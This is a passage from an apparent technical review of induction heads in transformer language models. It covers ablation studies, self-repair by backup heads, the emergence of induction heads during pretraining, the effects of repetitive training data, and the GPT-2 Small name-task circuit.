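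The type of task seems at least as important. In the tests with "Foo" and "Bar", the answer is always a label that already appears in the prompt, and the model can learn what the label means only from the examples. An induction head can help by copying the right label. The tests by Yin and Steinhardt are meant to have answers that can't be copied from the prompt, so a representation of the task should help more. Removing literal copying heads from Llama-2-7b likewise left translation intact.

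Bajaj and colleagues used a few-shot task that consists entirely of copying. Each prompt contains lists of 14 letters in random order. The first nine lists are each followed by an exact copy, and the model must copy the tenth. The researchers measured how often the model followed a letter it had recalled with the next letter in the list.

| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
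|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Removing 50 induction heads did more damage than removing 50 random heads in all four models. Removing 100 random heads also did severe damage, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it did more than removing 100 induction heads. Removing that many heads may break the model in ways that have little to do with induction. The results also vary a lot between prompts. In the base version of Llama, Bajaj and colleagues found that removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads.

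This task is harder than copying a single repeated passage because the lists use only 25 letters. By the time the model has to copy the tenth list, each letter in that list has appeared about eleven times, usually followed by a different letter. Matching a single letter would therefore give many conflicting predictions. The intact models must also use more of the preceding letters or favour the most recent list.

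The simpler test by Bajaj and colleagues used 500 random words and one repeat. Removing 100 induction heads from Mistral-7B-Instruct lowered the probability of the word that had followed the repeated one from about 0.04 to 0.014, while removing 100 random heads raised it to 0.069. Some of the other heads may therefore normally suppress this kind of copying.

These results fit the idea that induction heads matter most when the model can find the answer in its prompt. The evidence is still indirect, because Bajaj and colleagues didn't exclude FV heads from removal either, and their models might need those heads to recognise that the task is to copy a list. The few-shot averages are also hard to interpret. Kapl and colleagues used 19 tasks, partly taken from Yin and Steinhardt. In some of these, such as sorting news stories into a few topics or picking the first of five items, the answer usually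 appears somewhere in the prompt. Averaging them with tasks like translation could hide a strong dependence on induction heads in some tasks.

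## Backup heads, self-repair and the limits of ablation

When a researcher ablates a head, later layers may compensate, or other heads may already have been doing the same job. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that the head had a small role. Ablation can also exaggerate a head's role, because it gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

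A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. The total effect of an ablation is the change in that logit when later layers are free to respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit and ablation removes this contribution, so $\Delta\text{DE} = -2.0$. If the logit falls by only 0.5, self-repair is $-0.5 - (-2.0) = 1.5$, and changes elsewhere in the model have offset three-quarters of the loss.

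The same numbers can arise in different ways. The table shows three invented cases, each with one other component. The arrows run from the intact model to the ablated one.

| Case | Ablated head | Other component | Correct logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2.0 → 0 | 0 → 1.5 | 2.0 → 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Less erasure | 2.0 → 0 | −1.5 → 0 | 0.5 → 0 | 1.5 |
| Redundancy | 2.0 → 0 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 4.0 → 2.0 | 0 |

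In the backup case, another head starts promoting the answer after the first is ablated. In the erasure case, a later component was already cancelling most of the head's output, so the head's net contribution was only 0.5 and no other component replaced it. In the redundancy case, the other head behaves as before and the logit falls by the full 2.0, but the model may still answer correctly because the remaining 2.0 may be enough to keep the answer's logit above the alternatives.

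### Compensation in pretrained models

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found the first backup heads, in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". A few heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it. Removing them all together shrank the logit difference between the two names by only 5%, because other heads then promoted "Mary". The paper calls the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. Four of them closely resembled name movers even before the ablation.

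Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main name movers caused a somewhat larger drop in the gap, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each group separately.

The effect isn't limited to names or to small models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge. They resample-ablated one whole attention layer at a time. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 did more to promote the model's original answer. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later attention and MLP layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

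*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Both studies used narrow tasks and removed several heads at once. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, and they found self-repair for many heads in later layers.

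The repair was usually partial and varied a lot from token to token. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted how much ablating the head would change the logit. Sometimes ablating a head that had been promoting the correct token raised that token's logit. A single percentage for how much a model repairs a head would therefore leave out most of what happens.

### What offsets the loss

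Some self-repair is just arithmetic. Before the unembedding, a normalisation layer divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest. The new factor $S'$ is then smaller, which scales up everything that remains. If no other component comes after the head, the change in the logit is

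$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5, so rescaling alone repairs 0.19. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values on individual tokens.

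MLP neurons also contribute to self-repair. Some suppress the answer that an earlier head promotes, and suppress it less once that head is ablated. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the final MLP layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The overall share of repair due to such neurons is hard to estimate, because many others change slightly in both directions and the changes largely cancel. The neurons involved differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

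*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it makes a second "love" less likely and "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head except this behaviour and kept 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

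When name movers predict "Mary", head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, suppress "Mary". Ablating the name movers leaves these heads with less to suppress, and McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two heads. Backup heads instead promote the name they attend to, and they attend to it less while the name movers are copying it.

Backup heads may do more than replace ablated heads. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers also copy names in other text, and that they start doing so on this task when given the input that the name movers normally receive. Perhaps several heads can do the same job, and later ones do less of it when an earlier one has already done it. Consistent with this idea, one head in GPT-2 Medium promotes the correct token less when the researchers add its own output to its input.

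The 30% for rescaling and the 39% for copy suppression can't be added up, because the first is a share of the direct effect, measured on ordinary text, and the second is a share of the self-repair on one task. The share for rescaling also depends heavily on the setting. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put it at no more than 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

Ahmad and colleagues also question whether anything switches on at all after an ablation. In four chat models that judge statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (intact) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the opposite verdict). Over this range, they model the contribution of a later component as a straight line:

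$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with $\text{own} = 0.4$ and $\gamma = -0.5$ contributes −0.1 in the intact model, 0.4 when the signal is gone and 0.9 when it is reversed. The contribution of a spare that activates only after a failure would instead stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads tested fit the line, all with negative slopes.

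This is good evidence that much compensation is gradual and already present in the intact model. But it doesn't show that backup heads are suppressors, because a head that copies "Mary" a little more whenever earlier heads copy it a little less would also have a negative slope.

### Backup and redundancy among induction heads

Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. Yet removing one induction head often does little harm. Redundancy would explain both, and how it works is clear in a small model.

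Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only model to label an image by matching it to one of two labelled images shown just before. All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. Accuracy was about 98% whether only the strongest of these heads was switched on or only the other seven were.

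The second-layer heads run in parallel, so none of them can react to the loss of another. The weaker heads must already have been doing the job. Suppose three heads each add 3 to the logit of the correct label, which would otherwise tie with one alternative. The model gives the correct label a probability of 99.99% with all three heads, 99.8% with two, 95% with one and 50% with none. Removing any one of the three barely changes the probability, though they all contribute equally.

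In pretrained models, the evidence comes from removing several heads at once. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) mean-ablates the five heads with the highest induction scores in each of six models. It measures copying by how much better the model predicts the second copy of a random block than the first.

| Model | Heads in total | Copying lost without the top five |
|---|---|---|
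| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 60.8% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 3.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 63.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 60.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% |

GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large copy almost as well without their five strongest induction heads. Five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-2.8B has the most heads and still lost 41.3%.

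Wang also grouped the heads of GPT-2 Small by how strongly their weights connect. One group contains the five induction heads, a strong previous-token head (4.11) and 24 others. Removing head 4.11 alone reduced copying by 1.9%, and removing the 24 others reduced it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 together reduced it by 72.9%, even though the induction heads were still in place. Some of the 24 can apparently compensate for the loss of head 4.11, perhaps because they also pass on information about preceding tokens. A researcher who removed only head 4.11 could wrongly conclude that induction in GPT-2 Small hardly needs previous-token heads. Singh and colleagues found similar redundancy in their small model, where three previous-token heads fed overlapping sets of induction heads.

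*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar threshold in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the top induction head had little effect on the model's ability to recognise patterns in ten-example prompts, but ablating more than three heads effectively disabled that ability.

These results from pretrained models don't distinguish redundancy from backup, because the researchers didn't score the surviving heads again after the ablation. No one seems to have published such a test for induction heads in large models. The closest evidence is Kamath and colleagues' experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which other heads compensated unless the researchers froze those heads' attention. This suggests that some surviving heads change where they attend, at least on one prompt.

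Gong and colleagues demonstrated a fuller test on the name task. They measured the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and with the name movers already removed, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They then removed the name movers and held the heads they had identified at their original outputs. The gap between the two names shrank sharply, so the change in these heads' behaviour had been sustaining the answer. If the heads had merely been redundant, holding their outputs fixed would have made no difference.

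Copy suppression may also hide part of what induction heads do. McDougall and colleagues found that heads that match prefixes on repeated random tokens but suppress the token they attend to also tend to suppress names in the name task. Head 10.7 had the highest score in GPT-2 Small on both measures. If induction heads supply the prediction that such a head suppresses, removing the induction heads should also reduce the suppression. The correct logit would then fall by less than the induction heads' direct effect, even if no other head took over the copying.

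### When ablation exaggerates a role

Ablating a head can also lower the correct logit by more than the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 1.5, self-repair is −1.0. Later components may depend on the head's output, in which case its role is larger than its direct effect. But the ablation may also have put the model in a state that no text could produce, causing later layers to fail for reasons unrelated to the head's normal function.

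Wang's experiments probably include examples of such damage. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing 32 random heads from outside the induction group reduced copying by 63.5%. Removing the model's five induction heads had a similar effect, so that result is weak evidence that those heads matter. In GPT-2 Large, removing a group of 184 heads reduced copying by 108.5%, meaning the model predicted the second copy worse than the first. Its loss on ordinary text also rose by 4.8 nats, which suggests general damage.

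Replacing a head's output with an average, even a carefully chosen one, can remove more or less than a researcher intends. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examines neurons in GPT-2 Small that help set how confident the model's predictions are. Ablating induction heads made most of these neurons much less active on repeated text, but replacing the heads' outputs with their average on repeated text left the neurons' activity about the same. The heads therefore seem to signal that the text is repeating, as well as which token comes next. An average over ordinary text would mostly remove the repetition signal, which an average over repeated text preserves. Using the ordinary-text average could make induction heads look more important for copying a particular token than they are, because it also disturbs the model's confidence.

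### Reducing both errors

Removing heads in growing groups, starting with the strongest, makes redundancy easier to see than removing them one at a time. Removing larger groups also does more general damage to the model, so researchers should track the loss on ordinary text and compare each step with removing random heads. Singh and colleagues did the opposite, keeping one head and removing the others in its layer, which shows what each head can do alone.

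Choosing those random heads is difficult. Crosbie and Shutova took them from the same layers as the induction heads, while Bajaj and colleagues excluded any head among the top 300 by induction score. Ideally a control would do both, but a large induction group may leave too few other heads in those layers. In Pythia-2.8B, Wang's induction group had 443 heads, and half of the heads in his layer-matched control came from that group. Removing this control reduced copying by 90.5%, compared with 2.9% for a control of the same size that avoided the group but ignored layers.

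Resample ablation keeps a head's output realistic, but McGrath and colleagues found the results noisy and used 15 replacements for each prompt. Repeating the experiment with zero and mean ablation shows whether the finding depends on the method. Varying the strength of the signal, as Ahmad and colleagues do, is a more thorough check, because standard ablations remove different amounts of the signal on different prompts. Freezing the final normalisation factor removes the part of self-repair that is only rescaling.

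Researchers should also report direct and total effects together, in logits as well as accuracy. If ablating a head lowers the answer's logit by the head's full direct effect but accuracy stays the same, redundancy is the likely reason. If the logit falls by much less, researchers should then measure which later components changed, and whether they began promoting the answer or stopped suppressing it.

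## How induction heads form and change during pretraining

Ablating induction heads shows what a finished model loses without them. Researchers can also compare checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved during training, to see when the heads appear and what else changes at the same time.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues tracked prefix-matching scores and the token-loss difference, which is how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, through the training of dozens of models. In models with more than one layer, both rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The token-loss difference was less than 0.15 nats before this rise and stayed at about 0.4 nats after it. In the large models, the rise came only 1% to 2% of the way through training.

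The change is also visible in the overall training loss. Normally the loss falls more and more slowly, but here it briefly falls faster, which leaves a bump in the curve, the only one in the run. Most new abilities, such as arithmetic, affect too few tokens to visibly change the loss, so the bump suggests a widespread change in the model's predictions. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, show neither the bump nor the jump in token-loss difference.

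The result doesn't depend on comparing those two positions. Before the change, predictions largely stop improving after about 50 tokens of context, but after the change they keep improving past that point. Olsson and colleagues also found no scheduled change in the training settings, such as the learning rate, that could explain the timing. Some small models they trained on a different dataset went through the same change.

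This is still only a correlation. The large models had about 15 checkpoints each, so events that were well separated in training could appear simultaneous. Both changes could also have a common cause. Once a model learns to use one layer's output in a later layer, it can form induction heads and other mechanisms that need several layers.

The mechanism behind the token-loss difference may change even while the difference stays constant at 0.4 nats. The model keeps getting better at predicting the 50th token, so it must also keep getting better at the 500th to maintain the gap. Other mechanisms may provide that later improvement.

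Studies of small models have tracked the change more closely. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, saved 30 checkpoints per model over a billion tokens. In a 125-million-parameter model, prefix-matching and copying scores jumped at about the same time, and accuracy at copying random tokens rose slightly later. Part of this delay comes from the measure, because accuracy doesn't change when the correct token moves from last place to second. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained the 14-million-parameter Pythia model with a checkpoint every 100 steps. The researchers perturbed the model's weights and found that its losses on repeated patterns started to vary together just after the heads' induction scores began to rise. Both results fit the idea that the heads drive the change in behaviour,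 but only for copying in small models.

### Making the change happen earlier

For stronger evidence about cause, Olsson and colleagues made induction heads easier to form and checked whether the improvement in token-loss difference moved with them. They did this with the architecture that blends each token's key with the previous token's. At position $j$, a head's key becomes

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

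The model learns $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.3, the key at "Dursley" in "Mrs Dursley" is 30% the key for "Dursley" and 70% the key for "Mrs". A head at a later "Mrs" whose query matches the key for "Mrs" can then attend to "Dursley" without a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

This change let one-layer models develop a large token-loss difference and made that difference appear earlier than usual in models with two or more layers. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might have come early and the rest at the usual time.

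The experiment is more convincing than the original correlation because the researchers intervened by changing the architecture. However, blended keys also help heads other than induction heads, for example by making it easier for any head to look for a two-token phrase. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large token-loss difference. They rate the evidence for large models as weak because the altered architecture made less difference there and other mechanisms could take over later in training.

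### Why models of different sizes change at the same time

Model size hardly affects when induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size $B$, the number of texts the model processes before each update to its weights, and the context size $C$, the number of tokens in each text. They found that the number of updates before prefix-matching scores start to rise is roughly

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

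With texts of 1,024 tokens and a batch size of 16, induction heads form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With a batch size of 512, they form after about 780 updates, or 410 million tokens. Larger batches therefore mean that induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens.

Model size was not a significant predictor across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, although the researchers trained only those with up to 350 million themselves and used the public Pythia models for larger sizes. The predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986, but this probably overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts include the batch and context sizes, which vary widely between runs.

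The formula helps explain a result from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024). *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* reports that induction heads emerge in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens, regardless of model size. All these models train on batches of 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens per batch. For these settings, the formula predicts that scores start to rise around step 390.

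Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) agree with this. Xu calculates a head's selectivity by dividing its attention to the correct token by its average attention elsewhere, so a head with no preference scores 1. The head that eventually became the model's strongest induction head scored 0.2 at step 256 and 3.9 at step 512. By step 1,000, the model's best head scored 125.

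The head's output began to change before its attention did. Xu estimated how many independent directions the output occupies across 2,000 test sequences. Between steps 64 and 256, this number rose from 2.6 to 27, while the head still showed no preference for the correct token. The head may therefore become more sensitive to its input before its induction score jumps abruptly. Heads that take on other roles show similar increases, so this isn't specific to induction.

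A model that forms induction heads earlier isn't always better. When Aoyama and colleagues trained models on a fixed total of one billion tokens, increasing the batch size up to 64 texts lowered the final loss. Larger batches raised it, even though induction heads formed after fewer updates.

### Induction heads that take on another role

Function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs represent the task in a few-shot prompt, appear later than induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared eight checkpoints of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and FV heads around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Average induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while FV scores kept rising until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared and then kept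 rising gradually.

Many heads that became strong FV heads first scored as high on induction as the dedicated induction heads. As training continued, their induction scores fell and their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that shifted from FV to induction. They suggest two possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. In this account, the model first learns the simple copying rule, which helps a little with few-shot tasks, and some heads later replace it with the more effective FV mechanism. This would explain why the change goes in only one direction, and why FV heads form later and in slightly deeper layers. It would also fit the finding that removing induction heads with low FV scores from finished models has only a small effect on few-shot accuracy. But it doesn't explain the FV heads whose induction scores were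 low throughout training.

The other explanation is that FV heads combine induction with something else. On this view, a head still performs induction, but its induction score falls because its attention now serves several purposes. This would explain why heads that score well on one measure tend to score well on the other. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing FV heads without significant induction scores still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy, which is surprising if those heads depend on induction.

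That objection is weaker than it seems, because the ablation of FV heads spared only those in the top 2% for induction. Many of the heads it removed rank not far below that cutoff and could still have done some induction. The falling scores may be better evidence against the second explanation. Repeated random tokens contain no other task, so a head that had kept its full ability to do induction would be unlikely to attend elsewhere.

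Neither explanation shows that a model needs induction heads to develop FV heads. Heads in the middle layers might learn to copy first only because copying reduces the loss early in training. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see how this affects the development of FV heads.

Concept heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word, may develop in a similar way. In OLMo-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues found that some of the top concept heads had high scores for copying single tokens before they became concept heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. That model trained on far less text, so some of its heads may not have finished changing, but the models differ in other ways too. FV heads and concept heads overlap, so the findings about the two groups may partly describe the same heads.

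### Different heads, similar algorithm

The heads that do induction early in training often differ from those that do it at the end. Xu tracked every head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at ten checkpoints per model, and counted a head as an induction head if its selectivity was at least 50. The table shows some of the largest changes and one head that stayed strong.

| Model | Head | Selectivity when induction heads first appeared | Selectivity at the end of training |
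|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Layer 4, head 4 | 172 | 182 |
| Pythia 1B | Layer 5, head 7 | 164 | About 50 |
| OLMo 1B | Layer 12, head 8 | 1 | 56 |
| OLMoE | Layer 7, head 15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE | Layer 6, head 1 | 156 | 1 |
| OLMoE | Layer 9, head 8 | 25 | 165 |

In each model, only about a third of the heads that counted as induction heads at either the first or the last of these points counted at both. Each model had only three or four induction heads at the end of training, so one head can change this fraction a lot. In OLMo 1B, the overlap is low because new heads joined later, and no early induction head dropped out. But in OLMoE, the two strongest early heads lost almost all their preference for the correct token, so a slightly different threshold wouldn't have kept them in the set.

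Some former induction heads became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token. In Xu's ablations, these heads no longer mattered for the induction task, but others that had become duplicate-token heads still contributed. A search for induction heads in the finished model would miss them. The ablation results are less certain than the attention scores because even the intact models do badly on this task.

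Attention sinks develop differently from induction heads. In OLMo 1B, three induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, but it took 264 billion for half of all heads to become sinks. In all three models, heads that became sinks remained sinks.

This turnover makes it harder to connect the early change with the results of ablating finished models. The induction heads that a researcher removes at the end of training may include few of those that formed when the token-loss difference jumped.

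Tigges and colleagues examined whether a model's method for a task changes when the heads involved change. They studied Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training, using the same name task that revealed backup heads in GPT-2 Small. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. On another task, a head in layer 5 that helps the model continue a sequence of numbers weakened near the end of training, as a head in layer 11 took over.

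To check whether the algorithm also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues split the name task into three steps, one of which uses information from induction heads or duplicate-token heads. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads that did each step and measured how much of the relevant effect on the model's answer went through them. The shares were generally above 50% and didn't shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. The algorithm therefore seems to stay the same while the heads that carry it out change. They suggest that self-repair may help keep performance stable, but they didn't test this.

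The finding covers one simple task in one family of models, and more complex tasks may be solvable by several algorithms. Larger models also tended to keep more of the same heads and MLPs in their circuits, so the instability of Pythia-160M may not be typical. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) also found that heads can change roles, with those involved in recalling facts often switching from inactive to specialised and back.

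Chance also plays a large part in which heads become induction heads. Fittschen and colleagues trained their baseline 12-layer model three times with different random seeds. Twelve of the 144 heads became induction heads, each in only one run. When the three runs instead started from the same model, already trained on English but with its token embeddings reset, the induction heads overlapped by 83% on average between runs. A network can therefore retain a strong tendency to use particular heads for induction even after losing its learned token embeddings.

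Induction can also survive the addition of new layers during training. In the grown model that Kapl and colleagues studied, the early additions disrupted prefix matching, but it soon recovered.

### Repetition within a text and across the training data

Induction heads seem to form because copying lowers the training loss. Models with a separate component for copying, as in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, develop fewer of them. The amount and kind of repetition in the training data should therefore affect how induction heads form.

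Aoyama and colleagues separated two properties of repeated word pairs. Frequency is the share of tokens at which a word recurs after an earlier pair, as in "A B … A". Reliability is how often B then follows again. They trained 60 two-layer models on sequences generated from the word-pair statistics of real English, each with a different combination of the two. The boundary between models that formed induction heads and models that didn't was roughly

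$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.1, this gives a minimum reliability of about 0.37, though 0.3 was enough in practice. At a frequency of 0.01, the minimum rises to about 0.89.

Reliability matters more than frequency. With a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, repeated pairs made up 9% of the data and no induction heads formed. When the two values were swapped, induction heads formed, even though repeated pairs still made up 9% of the data. This makes sense because a head that copies B would be right only 10% of the time in the first case, compared with 90% in the second.

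Repetition alone wasn't enough. In fully synthetic data where each word's probability didn't depend on the word before it, no heads reached high prefix-matching scores even when both values were 0.9, though other measures detected some induction-like behaviour in these models. Grouping words into categories, or making a few words much more common than the rest, mattered only near the boundary. These experiments used small models and artificial text, so the exact boundary may not apply to large models trained on real documents.

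*Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimated how much each text in real training data contributed to induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. It then retrained the models with the most influential texts (at most 10% of the total) removed or duplicated. Removing these texts delayed or weakened the heads' formation, and duplicating them sped it up. Removing or duplicating random texts had little effect.

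The most influential texts were highly repetitive. They included LaTeX and XML files, database records and apparent garbage such as "AczgAczgAczg". Influential texts occurred evenly throughout training, and scores still rose when the researchers ignored 95% of the texts in a short window around the transition, so induction heads don't depend on a few special documents. In the main experiments, the altered models eventually reached scores similar to those of the originals, so the influential texts mainly affect how fast induction heads develop.

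Repeating documents many times during training can have the opposite effect. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of which appeared only once. In one case, 10% of the training tokens came from a small set of documents repeated about 100 times, and a model with 800 million parameters performed nearly as badly as an ordinary one with 340 million. The harm was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, roughly where the model began to memorise the repeated documents.

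Repeated training data harmed copying much more than general prediction. The researchers measured the damage by effective model size, the size of an ordinary model with the same score. With 3% repeated data and the most harmful number of repeats, effective size fell by a factor of at most 1.15 on new text, but by a factor of up to three on a test that repeated a paragraph of Harry Potter 11 times. In the worst cases, extra copies of the paragraph didn't improve the models' predictions at all.

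On average, prefix-matching scores fell as much as they would if the model's size were reduced by a factor of 1.47, although one passage of the paper gives a factor of two. This drop was out of proportion to the damage to general prediction only when the share of repeated data was low. Copying was disproportionately damaged over a wider range of shares.

A model can predict a phrase that recurs within a text by looking back at its earlier occurrence, but when a whole document recurs across training, the model can memorise it and has less need to look back. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorisation also uses up much of the model's capacity, which would explain why general prediction suffers too. Their experiments fit this account but don't directly show that memorisation displaces induction heads.

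### Whether stronger induction heads improve in-context learning

If induction heads drive in-context learning, training data that strengthens them should also improve in-context learning. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, removing influential texts from the training data reduced both induction scores and a version of the token-loss difference, and duplicating those texts increased both. This is better evidence than a correlation between models whose training data was not altered, but the repetitive texts might also teach a model to use context in other ways. The paper acknowledges that such confounds are possible.

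The benefit of early induction heads can be temporary. Fittschen and colleagues compared a new model with models that had already had one round of training, either on 100 million words of English or on sequences of part-of-speech tags. The pretrained models formed induction heads sooner. While only they had induction heads, their advantage in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, peaked at about 30% for English and 17% for the tags. It then shrank as the new model formed its own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words into the second round of training. Another model, first trained on artificial sequences of brackets, had a 15% advantage before any of the models had induction heads, so induction heads can't explain every early gain.

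*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* directly tested the few-shot performance of models trained with and without short snippets that repeat 20 random tokens. The models had 130 million, 500 million or 1 billion parameters. At the start of training, each ordinary text had a 50% chance of being preceded by a snippet, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

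The snippets raised induction scores but didn't consistently improve few-shot performance. The best 1-billion-parameter model trained with synthetic snippets averaged 24.3 across 14 standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for the model trained only on natural text. On simpler tasks, such as choosing or transforming a word, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. These tasks are better evidence that higher induction scores don't guarantee better in-context learning, because the benchmark averages are so low that they might not show modest differences in ability.

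This doesn't contradict the results of *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which measured the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy. That study also duplicated influential natural texts in the training data, while the other added random tokens, from which the model learns nothing about language.

Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer reduced few-shot performance more than removing random heads, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text. The researchers conclude that the natural-text models rely on a more concentrated set of induction heads, while training with snippets produces more redundant ones. The smaller drop in the models trained with snippets therefore doesn't mean that they need induction less.

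## Induction heads as parts of larger circuits

In the two-layer mechanism, an induction head's output goes straight to the unembedding and raises the logit of the copied token. In a deeper model, later heads can also use that output for something other than copying. Researchers have traced this in most detail in GPT-2 Small, on the name task that revealed backup heads.

### Finding the name that isn't repeated

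Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 Small does this reliably. Over 100,000 such sentences, it prefers the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between their logits is 3.56. *Interpretability in the Wild* explains this behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which works as follows:

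1. At "went", previous-token heads record that the preceding word was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads use the record to attend to "went". Both write a signal that this name is a repeat and where it appeared before.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal.
4. The signal changes the queries of the name movers, which also act at "to". It steers them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it.

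| Type of head | Heads | Acts at | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" |

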